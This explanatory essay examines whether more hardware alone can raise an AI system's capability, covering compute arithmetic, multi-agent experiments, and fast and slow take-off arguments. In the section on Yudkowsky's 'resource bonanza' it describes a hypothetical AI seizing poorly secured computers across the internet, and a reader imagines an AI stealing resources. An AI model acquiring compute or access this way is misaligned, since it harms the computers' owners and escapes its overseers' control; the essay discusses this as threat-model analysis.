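# Can More Computing Power Alone Make an Existing AI System More Capable? Retraining Costs and Take-off Speed

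## How AI models are trained and run, and five ways to use more hardware

AI systems such as chatbots run on large numbers of specialised chips, and AI companies keep buying more. Researchers disagree about how much extra chips would improve an existing system. Some think an AI given far more hardware would quickly become far more capable. Others think a trained neural network gains little from extra hardware until its developers retrain it, and that retraining costs so much and takes so long that progress stays slow. A third group agrees that retraining causes delay but thinks capability could still rise rapidly. The disagreement affects forecasts of take-off, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

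### Weights, training and inference

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write an answer, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

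Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, produces a base model. Developers feed the network an enormous amount of text and have it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training software calculates how each weight contributed to the error, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

All training after that point is post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task repeatedly and the software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes RL in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest. Jakub Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at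 OpenAI, gives most of the credit to the earlier stage in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that other methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. The wider dispute is partly about how much post-training can add to a given base model.

Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Inference doesn't change the weights, so a model that has answered a billion questions has the same weights it had at release. Some products keep notes on earlier conversations, but they only add those notes to the text the model reads.

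Most current language models use a design called the transformer, which passes every token through a fixed number of layers. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) points out that a common word in a predictable place needs far less processing than a rare word in an unfamiliar construction, but both receive the same amount. Because the number of layers is fixed, extra chips cannot add steps to the calculation for a single token. The result is the same on one machine as on a thousand, apart from tiny rounding differences.

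Researchers have built some models that vary the amount of computation per token. In *Mixture-of-Depths*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024) trained transformers that send only some tokens through the full calculation at a given layer and let the rest skip it. These models matched ordinary ones trained with the same amount of computation, and needed only a fraction of the computation per pass when running. The design saves work on easy tokens, but developers fix the maximum computation in advance, so an owner with spare chips can't use them to get a better answer. Networks that loop through the same layers a variable number of times come closer to making that possible. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) studies such networks, but still describes most large language models as using a fixed amount of computation per token.

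### What a token and a training run cost

The unit of computation here is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Two rules of thumb cover most of what follows. If N is the number of active weights and D the number of tokens in the training text, then

- training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP;
- inference takes about 2 × N FLOP per token.

Both figures come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The 2 arises because the network uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition per token. Training starts with that same forward pass and then adds a backward pass, which traces the error back through the layers. The appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains that the backward pass computes how the error depends on the weights and on the intermediate results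 passed between layers. Each of these two steps takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so the total is three times 2N, or 6N, per training token.

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. For these models, N counts only the weights that a token uses, which can be far fewer than the model contains.

Training a model with 100 billion active weights on 10 trillion tokens of text requires 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Producing one token with it requires 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so the training run used as much computation as the finished model would need to process 30 trillion tokens, three times the length of its training text. A single answer therefore takes very little computation compared with training. However, *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a study by Epoch AI, a research group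 that tracks AI computing, notes that inference over a model's lifetime often takes far more computation than training did.

The rules omit attention, the operation in which a transformer compares each token with the tokens before it. The work this takes grows with the length of the text. By the formula that Kaplan and colleagues give, the ratio of this extra work to 2N is the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width, which is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. If the example model has 80 layers and a width of 10,000, which gives roughly 100 billion weights, attention adds less than 1 per cent to the computation for a text of 1,000 tokens, 10 per cent for one of 12,000, and 100 per cent for one of 120,000.

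The error tends to be small for training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, checked the formula against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. About 5 per cent of that model's training used texts of 131,000 tokens, and most of the rest used texts of about 8,000. The simple formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent. The 2N rule needs more caution for inference on very long texts.

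### Five uses of more hardware

With ten times as many chips, the owner of the example model could run it faster, run more copies of it, allow longer reasoning or more attempts at each task, train the model further, or train a larger successor.

Running the model faster means spreading the arithmetic for each token over more chips, so that it gives the same answers sooner. The speedup is limited because a model writes its tokens one after another, each depending on those before it, and chips that share a layer have to exchange results before the next layer can start. The chips also have to fetch the weights from memory, about 200 gigabytes for the example model if each weight takes up 16 bits. For this reason, a November 2026 report by Jason Li, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compares hardware for inference by memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second.

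Running more copies is simpler, since the weights are a file that the owner can load onto any machine with room for them. Ten times as many chips can run roughly ten times as many copies, which produce roughly ten times the output if there is enough separate work for them. Each copy performs any given task only as well as the original.

Letting a model think longer is a form of inference scaling, which means improving results by using more computation per task while the weights stay the same. The computation per token is fixed, but a model can generate more tokens by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It can also attempt a problem many times, with a checking program or a vote selecting one of the attempts. In games such as Go, a search program can call the network thousands of times to look ahead before each move.

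The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw this effect when it tested models on "The Last Ones", a hacking exercise on a simulated computer network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model it tested could complete the exercise with a budget below 30 million tokens. At 2N per token, that many tokens would require 6 × 10^18 FLOP from the example model, a millionth of its training computation, or somewhat more with attention included. The extra computation made the difference between a model being able to do the task and not being able to do it at all. Running a model faster or running more copies on separate jobs can't do that unless time is short.

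Longer thinking and more copies compete for the same chips. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of a new model that needs a hundred times more inference per task. Its developer can run it on only 1 per cent as many tasks at once. The two uses also overlap. A hundred copies can each serve a different customer, but if they all work on one problem and some method selects the best result, they amount to one system that makes more attempts.

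The owner can train the existing model further, through fine-tuning or RL, which changes its weights. In RL, the model first writes its attempts, at 2N FLOP per token, and the software then trains it on them at 6N, for a total of about 8N. For the example model, a round of RL on 100 billion tokens would take 8 × 10^22 FLOP, a little over 1 per cent of the compute used in pretraining. Real rounds vary enormously in size, but further training need not mean repeating the whole pretraining run.

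A larger successor does require a new training run from the start, which is what "retraining" means below. Kaplan and colleagues found that the prediction error of language models falls smoothly as weights, training text and computation grow, with diminishing returns if either the weights or the text stays fixed while the other increases. A successor with ten times the weights and ten times the text of the example model would need 6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a hundredfold increase. Each token it processed would also take ten times as much computation, because computation per token is proportional to model size when texts are short, according to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a leading training run at two to four months.

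Running the model faster, running more copies of it, and letting it think longer don't change its weights, so only these three count as "compute alone". Training the model further or building a successor also uses the new chips, but both produce a different model and require training data and engineering.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing these five uses of hardware. The claim that ten times the hardware makes an AI ten times as powerful may refer to running more copies, while the reply that hardware adds nothing until the next training run may refer to the quality of a single token. Both can be right, and neither is about longer thinking. Looking only at total output also hides the difference between uses, as an example in Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* shows. A developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model and 10^26 to run it. Another 10^26 FLOP could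 run twice as many copies, doubling the output. Used for training instead, it could double the output by producing a more efficient model, with no increase in inference compute. Both options use the same total compute and produce the same output, but only the second replaces the weights. In practice, compute can be exchanged between training and inference this way only within a limited range.

### Take-off and the terms around it

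*AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, distinguishes a "soft" take-off, which lasts years or decades, from a "hard" or fast one. One reason it gives for a soft take-off is that the learning algorithm might demand too much of the available hardware, which is similar to the argument about retraining costs.

A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power already in place that a new AI system could use at once. *Hardware overhang*, from the forecasting project AI Impacts, adds that, as a result, many copies of a powerful AI probably exist as soon as the first one does. Other writers use the similar phrase "compute overhang" for a situation in which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs to produce successors to existing systems. *Taboo “compute overhang”* recommends avoiding the phrase or defining it at each use.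 Here, "overhang" always means a hardware overhang as defined above.

Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If a new method lets developers reach a given result with a quarter of the computation, a run of 10^25 FLOP with that method counts as 4 × 10^25. The multiplier can depend on the size of the run. Tom Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where mixture-of-experts improves efficiency 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times at 10^25. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that effective compute for AI training has recently risen about tenfold a year.

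A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress driven by AI improving AI software, with the amount of hardware held fixed. Better AI does more research, which yields better software, which improves the AI again. In simulating this loop, Forethought counts as software every source of progress other than additional computing power, including algorithms, data, fine-tuning and techniques for longer thinking. A software intelligence explosion is therefore nearly the reverse of "compute alone", because the models change while the hardware doesn't, and many of those changes require some kind of training.

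One question is whether, and by how much, more computing power can make an existing AI system more capable while its weights stay the same. Experiments on present models can largely answer it. A separate question is whether the cost and length of training runs would keep take-off slow once AI systems do most of the research on their successors. That is a forecast, and answering the first question does not settle it. Longer thinking might help a great deal and then level off, in which case further progress would have to wait for training. Or it might help little, and take-off could still be fast if training runs became short and cheap enough.

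## The case that more hardware is enough

In December 2008, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in two blog posts, *Recursive Self-Improvement* and *Hard Takeoff*, that extra hardware could set off a fast take-off. He expected that some AI would one day pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours, and he thought a sudden gain in computing power was one way this could start.

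### Yudkowsky's resource bonanza

According to *Recursive Self-Improvement*, how fast an AI improves depends on how many good improvements are within its reach, how much computing power and other resources it has for finding them, and how well it uses those resources. Extra hardware increases only the resources. Normally they would grow gradually, as the AI reinvested what it earned. Yudkowsky calls it a "resource overhang" when the AI gets a large stock of them all at once.

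*Hard Takeoff* gives the example of an AI that runs on a thousand processors and is improving itself so slowly that the changes it has already identified would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly secured computers across the internet, or rents more cloud computing. Its methods stay the same, but it now has several orders of magnitude more computing power.

How much an AI gains from more hardware depends on its methods. With a crude algorithm, each equal step in performance takes several times more computation than the last. Yudkowsky would not fear Cyc, a huge hand-built collection of common-sense facts, even on a computer the size of the Moon. He puts the human brain at the other extreme, since it is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet lets us do vastly more. He concedes that evolution was also improving the brain's design, so the comparison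 doesn't isolate the effect of size. He guesses that an AI between these extremes might improve only ten times as fast with 10,000 times the computing power.

Under that guess alone, fifty years would shrink to five, which is not a hard take-off, so the rest of the speedup has to come from feedback. Every later improvement to the AI's code runs on 10,000 times as much hardware, so it contributes more to finding the next one. Yudkowsky compares this to a pile of uranium. Adding more of the same uranium can raise the number of further neutrons that each neutron leads to, on average, from 0.9994, at which the reaction dies out, to 1.0006, at which it grows.

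Yudkowsky also expressed the idea as an equation. If an outside force improves a system at its own pace, progress y is a function of time, y = f(t), but if the system's own output drives its improvement, then dy/dt = f(y). Similarly, the total return on a bond grows linearly if the owner spends the interest and exponentially if the owner reinvests it. Yudkowsky thought an AI that improved itself this way would either stall or improve explosively, because steady progress at a human pace would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. One of his examples of stalling was a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, which can rewrite itself once to run perhaps 50 per cent faster but gains nothing by doing so again. Another was Eurisko, an early AI program that improved its own rules of thumb for a while and then made little further progress.

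Yudkowsky's case rested on more than hardware. He called hardware improvement "in some ways the least interesting factor" and expected the real intelligence explosion to come once an AI could do AI theory. He also imagined an AI that could rewrite its own code, which critics say a trained neural network cannot do.

### Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more systematic in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5* (2014), part of Katja Grace's chapter-by-chapter summary for an online reading group, explains the three kinds of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all, much as humans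 can do things that other animals can't. Running a model faster leads towards speed superintelligence and running more copies leads towards collective superintelligence, but neither leads directly to quality superintelligence.

Bostrom links the kinds of superintelligence by claiming that each could in time develop the technology for the others. In a 2019 lecture, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks called this an odd conclusion, using vastly speeded-up intelligence as his example. The claim is easier to accept if it refers to research: enough human-level AIs, working fast enough, might well design a better AI. But that AI would be a new system, and the hardware would have helped only by supporting the research that produced it.

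Bostrom models take-off with a simple ratio, which Grace sets out in *Superintelligence 6* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard that is. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low for hardware, since a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. He concluded that a take-off lasting minutes to days, or months to a few years, was more likely than one lasting decades.

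Grace found the case for a fast take-off weak. She asks why, if hardware is cheap and useful, the developers of a human-level AI would not have bought it already, before reaching that level. One reader replied that the AI might earn or steal resources that its makers lacked, but thought this would matter only for a very small group, such as nine men in a basement, and not for a project as large as the wartime atomic bomb programme. Today's leading AI companies have enormous numbers of chips and are much closer in scale to the bomb programme.

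Bostrom's kind of overhang also needs the software to arrive late. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) imagines that computers keep getting cheaper while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find. Once someone finds them, copies of the AI spread across the existing machines and soon outnumber people. Hanson (2010), in *Is the City-ularity Near?*, doubted that any single theory of the mind would produce such a jump. He compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got a great many details right, and so improve gradually. Language models have followed Hanson's pattern more closely here, since developers have used more hardware at each step instead of leaving it idle until a final insight.

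### The machines that training leaves free

A newer version of the argument does not depend on a stock of idle hardware. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make it in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some people wanted to develop AI quickly so that the best systems would always need much of the world's hardware and no surplus could build up. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI which needed that much hardware might still discover algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand faster AIs run soon afterwards. They add that if building an AI takes more computing power than running it, the hardware becomes available when training ends and can run large numbers of fast-thinking AIs.

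The size of this overhang follows from the rules of thumb for training and inference. If the example model's training run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP lasted 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the machines performed about 7 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Generating one token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so the same machines could generate at most about 3.5 million tokens per second. They could therefore run up to about 70,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens per second each.

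The result of this calculation does not depend on the model's size. Training takes 6 × N × D FLOP over T seconds and inference takes 2 × N FLOP per token, so the freed machines can generate 3 × D / T tokens per second, three times the rate at which the model processed its training text. A model ten times as large, trained on the same text in the same 100 days, would need ten times the hardware, and that hardware could then run the same number of copies.

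Real output would be lower. During training, the network can process thousands of tokens in parallel because the whole text is already available, but it writes new tokens one at a time. Running many copies together lets them share each fetch of the weights from memory, but each copy needs its own memory to store intermediate results for everything it has read and written. If the example model has 80 layers and stores 20,000 numbers per layer for each token, at 16 bits per number, it needs 3.2 megabytes per token, or about 38 gigabytes for a text of 12,000 tokens.

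Suppose each chip achieved 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in training and had 80 gigabytes of memory, roughly the figures for Nvidia's H100. The training run then used about 1,700 chips with a total of 140,000 gigabytes. That would hold the working memory of about 3,600 copies, not counting the space needed for the weights. Designs that store a tenth as much per token would raise the limit to about 36,000. Attention on long texts and reading documents both take extra computation, and agents also have to wait for other programs to finish. Even so, a few thousand copies working day and night would be a very large staff, so this part of the overhang argument is well supported. The owner's main reason not to run them would be to use the machines for the next training run.

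On another page of the supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that transistors can switch billions of times per second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. They reason that even if the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, an AI could think 10,000 times faster than a human. They offer this to illustrate what physics permits, and it doesn't tell us how fast any existing network runs. AISI's hacking exercise took at least 30 million tokens, and a single copy of a model writing 50 tokens per second would need almost seven days to produce that many. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the exercise. The models probably read some of those tokens instead of writing them, which is faster, but they would still be far short of 10,000 times human speed.

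Higher speed would matter a great deal if hardware could provide it. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a third post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky imagines chip designers who are software running on the chips they design. The first doubling in chip speed takes 18 months. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. If physics allowed it, infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. Yudkowsky says that this isn't realistic and that it leaves out the important part, which is smarter minds.

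Put together, the argument for a rapid rise runs as follows:

1. When a capable AI appears, enough hardware to run many copies of it, or to run it much faster, already exists or soon becomes free.
2. The AI or its owner can put that hardware to use within days, without retraining.
3. Many fast copies can do things that one copy cannot do.
4. Those things include AI research, and each improvement the copies find speeds up the search for the next.

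Yudkowsky himself doubted that many copies of a mind add up to a more capable one. He notes in *Hard Takeoff* that a human has around four times the cranial volume of a chimpanzee, but four chimpanzees do not make a human. A thousand scientists who talk to each other also do not equal one scientist who has read everything they have read and can connect it directly. He thought capability would scale differently with the size, speed and number of minds. The overhang argument is therefore safest when it starts from an AI that can already do the important work, because extra copies then only have to do more of it. If the AI can't yet do that work, the argument depends on whether more copies can make up for the missing ability.

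### Many attempts at the same task

The simplest way for copies to achieve more than one copy is for all of them to try the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1 per cent and k = 100, the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent. Running 300 copies raises it to 95 per cent. Anyone who sees only the best result will then see a system that almost always succeeds, although its weights have not changed and each copy still fails 99 per cent of the time.

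If p = 0, the formula gives zero for any number of copies. If p is as small as one in a million, 70,000 attempts still have only about a 7 per cent chance of producing a success. It is also hard to tell in advance whether more attempts would help. A hundred failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of zero, but also with a rate of nearly 3 per cent, at which a few hundred more attempts would probably produce a success.

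Someone or something also has to recognise the right answer. A computer can do this with little computation for a mathematical proof in a formal language or a program with good tests, but a research plan or a business strategy has no such test. A vote among the copies works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, which is unlikely when p is 1 per cent. An imperfect checker is a partial solution. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts at p = 1 per cent, it accepts 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only about a one in six chance of being right, however many attempts the copies make.

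Checking helps most when it can be done during the task. Suppose a model attempts a task with 20 steps and gets each step right 80 per cent of the time. It completes the whole task in about 1.2 per cent of attempts. Running 100 full attempts, or 2,000 steps, gives a 69 per cent chance of at least one success. If a checker can test every step, three tries at each step give an 85 per cent chance and take 60 steps. The gain from more copies therefore depends as much on the task and its checks as on the amount of hardware.

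The formula also requires attempts to be independent, a condition that copies of one model meet poorly. A model might succeed in 1 per cent of its attempts across a large set of tasks. If its success rate is 1 per cent on every task, a hundred attempts at each will solve 63 per cent of them. But if it always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the others, a hundred attempts at each will still solve only 1 per cent. Copies share the same weights, so they share gaps in knowledge and mistaken habits of reasoning, which pushes real models some way towards the second case. Choosing randomly among likely tokens makes the copies' answers differ, but it can't supply a fact that all of them lack.

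### Work that copies cannot share

Copies can also divide a task between them. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among n workers, the speedup is

1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, ten copies finish about 5.3 times as fast as one, and 70,000 copies finish just under ten times as fast. If only 1 per cent must be done in sequence, the limit is a hundred times as fast. The sequential part includes deciding how to split the work, waiting for an experiment whose result determines the next one, and putting the pieces together.

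Faster copies shorten the sequential steps too, unless those steps consist of waiting for something outside the computer. In Grace's example, someone who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times as quickly, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. She suspects that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective superintelligence could, at least as well. But adding hardware is a much better way to get more copies than to get faster ones.

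### When teams of agents beat a single agent

Amdahl's law leaves out the overhead of coordination. Recent experiments have measured this overhead for AI agents, which are language models that work in steps, use tools such as web search and respond to what they find.

The largest controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They ran 260 combinations of task set, model and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In "independent" teams, agents worked alone and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the other three, agents reported to a coordinator, debated with each other, or did some of both. Every setup had the same tools and instructions, and the single agent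 got proportionally more rounds of work so that a team had no larger budget.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Change with the worst team structure | Change with the best team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% | −2% |
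| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

The changes are relative, so the best team in financial analysis raised the success rate from 35 to 63 per cent. Across all tasks and structures, the average change was −0.3 per cent.

Records of individual runs help explain the spread. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these one after another and covered less. The Minecraft tasks required crafting objects in a fixed order. To make a wall out of diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which was available instantly, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent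 did anything useful.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results. It suggests that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks, because there is less room to improve and the coordination overhead stays the same. Below that level, teams don't reliably help. Single agents in web research and command-line work scored well under 45 per cent, and the best teams gained little. The model correctly picked the best structure for 87 per cent of the combinations held back for testing, but explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in scores. The results for bug fixing and command-line work each come from 20 tasks per combination, so the small differences there may be noise.

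The independent teams did worst overall, with an average success rate of 37 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for single agents. This isn't a fair test of repeated attempts, because the design had no way to select the best answer. The results do show that adding more agents brings little benefit when nobody checks their work.

Because the budgets were equal, the comparison tests whether an owner should divide a given amount of computation among several agents. That is a serious limitation for the overhang argument, since an owner with newly freed hardware could give every agent a full budget. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the losses to agents running short of tokens for their own reasoning, and those losses might shrink with full budgets. The teams were also small, with at most four agents, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

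*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the overhang case, because each added agent used extra computation. The study used one to eight copies of the same model, each with its own personality and area of expertise. The copies took turns to speak for three rounds, reading everything said so far, and the first copy then wrote the answer. With small models of 7 or 8 billion weights, more copies made the results worse. With models of about 70 billion weights, accuracy tended to rise at first and then fall. In logical subjects, one of the larger models scored 27 percentage points lower with eight copies than with one.

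The computing required grew roughly with the square of the team's size, because every copy had to read what all the others had written. To check whether longer texts alone caused the decline, the researchers padded the conversations with neutral filler until all were equally long. One model's accuracy in abstract algebra still rose from 61 per cent with two copies to 73 per cent with four, then fell to 65 per cent with eight. This is weak evidence for a precise optimum, since each subject had only 17 questions, asked three times, and the difference between two copies and four was six answers out of 51. The models were also from 2024, and a free discussion with no checker is a poor way to organise a team. The large losses in logical subjects are harder to dismiss. Removing the personalities and expertise changed the scores, but they still rose and then fell as copies were added, so giving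 copies different roles did little to overcome their shared limits.

Better organisation can support much larger teams. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Qian and colleagues, who connected hundreds and even thousands of agents in a network where each passed its results only to its neighbours. This avoided the flood of text, and performance kept rising well beyond eight agents. The gains followed a logistic curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off.

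These experiments also leave out the user. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that earlier rules for scaling teams of agents came from tests without a user, and argues that anyone who wants to use a team where a single agent would do should have to justify it.

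## The case that improvement requires costly retraining

In 2008 Yudkowsky described a self-improving AI as a program that could read its own code, find a weak routine and write a better one. Such a program became known as a "seed AI". Companies went on to build neural networks, whose weights come from a long series of small adjustments during training rather than from a programmer. In April 2023 two writers on LessWrong argued that this difference makes a fast take-off much less likely than Yudkowsky had thought.

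On 6 April the pseudonymous author DragonGod published *Is "Recursive Self-Improvement" Relevant in the Deep Learning Paradigm?* Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, and recursive self-improvement is the loop in which a better AI makes a still better one. DragonGod had abandoned the draft three months earlier and admitted to having no technical grasp of machine learning. But the footnotes reproduce comments from reviewers who knew the field better, including their disagreements. On 27 April Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, made a related argument based on the efficiency of brains and the supply of chips.

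Their combined argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can make a trained network much more capable by editing its weights directly.
2. Extra hardware does nothing for a network whose weights stay fixed.
3. A more capable AI therefore has to be a successor, and training a successor takes a very large run.
4. Each further gain in ability takes more computation than the last.
5. So take-off is slow, lasting years rather than days.

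If every improvement requires a training run, progress comes in cycles. This requirement makes progress slow only if the cycles are long and stay long, so the case for slow progress depends heavily on the claim about diminishing returns.

### Rewriting code and training a successor

A programmer can speed up a program by replacing its sorting function and leaving everything else alone. DragonGod points out that training doesn't produce such cleanly separated parts. One commenter added that Yudkowsky's picture relied on a separation between fairly simple code and complex data. A network mixes the two in its weights, so checking that an edit has preserved some important property could be about as complicated as the weights themselves.

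Another commenter thought an AI might learn to predict the effects of editing weights, much as AI has learned to predict how proteins fold. DragonGod replied that an editor would have to measure how a weight affects performance on real examples to know which way to move it, and that this would save no computation because training already does the same calculation. The commenter pointed to researchers who had made a small maze-solving network head for the top right corner by adding a vector to its internal signals, but that experiment redirected an ability the network already had. A third participant accepted that useful edits were possible but doubted that they would take less computation than fine-tuning or RL. The premise is strongest as the modest claim that editing may work, but nobody has shown that it can replace training and use less computation.

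Without direct editing, self-improvement has to happen through successors. An AI helps to design a better model, its developers train that model, and the new model helps to design the next. DragonGod expected the cost of each round to limit the speed of take-off. Training runs already took months, and several generations would take a year or more even on an aggressive schedule. DragonGod guessed that going from human level to far above it would take years, and potentially decades.

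*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* describes seed AI as Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning took over, and treats the claim that a sufficiently capable AI will improve rapidly as separate from that guess. This defence is reasonable, because an AI can improve recursively by designing its successor as well as by rewriting itself. The two methods differ in how much each round costs and how long it takes, as DragonGod notes in a footnote.

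### Diminishing returns in numbers

DragonGod also argues that ability grows more slowly than the computation used to produce it, and that no clever algorithm can change this. This argument would apply even to a seed AI. It rests partly on the mathematics of computation. If solving a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, a computer ten times as powerful can handle problems only about 3.3 units larger, and one a thousand times as powerful can handle problems about ten units larger. If every possible algorithm for a problem faces such a limit, better programming can't remove it.

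The argument from computational complexity is weak. Complexity limits usually concern the hardest instances of a problem, and people have written programs that solve many practical instances of problems that are exponentially hard in theory. DragonGod replied that even with approximate and average-case solutions, the computation needed rarely grows only linearly with problem size. Still, nobody knows what "problem size" an AI researcher's work corresponds to, so we can't use the argument to estimate how fast an AI would improve.

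In their 2020 study of scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues found that when developers choose model size and training length well, a language model's prediction error is roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computation used in training. They measured error as the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

| Training computation | Prediction error |
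|---|---|
| 1× | 100% |
| 10× | 89% |
| 100× | 79% |
| 1,000× | 71% |
| 1,000,000× | 50% |

The example model's successor, trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, would use a hundred times as much computation to reduce the error by about a fifth. Halving the error would take 6 × 10^30 FLOP. The lower rows are only an illustration, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted the law to models far smaller than today's and no model can predict text perfectly. DragonGod took curves like this one as strong evidence against a sudden take-off.

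Suppose that the hardware is fixed and that each new level of ability needs ten times the computation of the previous one. If the first level takes a week of training, the second takes ten weeks and the third nearly two years. Now suppose that each new model finds algorithms ten times as efficient. Every level then takes a week, even though the returns to computation are as poor as before. If efficiency improves more than tenfold per level, progress accelerates. Diminishing returns therefore produce a slow take-off only if software improves more slowly than the computation needed for each level grows. The scaling law holds software constant, so it can't be used to determine whether this condition is met.

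### Cannell's bound

Cannell argues that a very fast take-off, in which an AI goes from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's within days or hours, is unlikely. He says it would require many orders of magnitude more computing power, more efficient chips or more efficient software, and that none of these is likely to arrive so quickly.

Yudkowsky wrote that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows. Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations per second on 10 watts. A millionfold improvement would leave about one electronvolt per operation, which he thinks is below the practical minimum for reliable conventional computing, where erasing information always uses some energy. Hypothetical "reversible" computers could use less, but he expects them to be much bulkier or slower, or to have other severe drawbacks.

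Readers disputed the physics in Cannell's argument. A simpler objection is that efficiency per watt doesn't limit total size. One reader of his earlier post on the subject remarked that a superintelligence could build a brain as big as a factory. Even if Cannell is right about the brain, this mainly means that vastly better chips won't appear overnight.

In 2023 Cannell put the world's existing stock of high-end AI chips at under a million, each performing about 10^15 FLOP per second. Together they could do about 10^26 FLOP a day. To estimate the computation needed to train a human-level AI, he started with a human lifetime of 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, and assumed the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second. After allowing for differences between brains and chips, he arrived at 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. He assumed that each level above human would need ten times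 as much computation as the last.

These figures give the following times for each successive training run, if an AI had every chip in the world and used them all perfectly:

| Computation for human level | First level above human | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12 days | 116 days | 3 years |

Cannell writes that at the low estimate an AI might climb three levels in a week. This slightly favors the opposing view, since the third run alone would take more than a week. The tenfold gap between levels is also fairly arbitrary. He notes that successive GPT models were more like a hundredfold apart, and with that spacing even the low estimate allows only one level in the first week.

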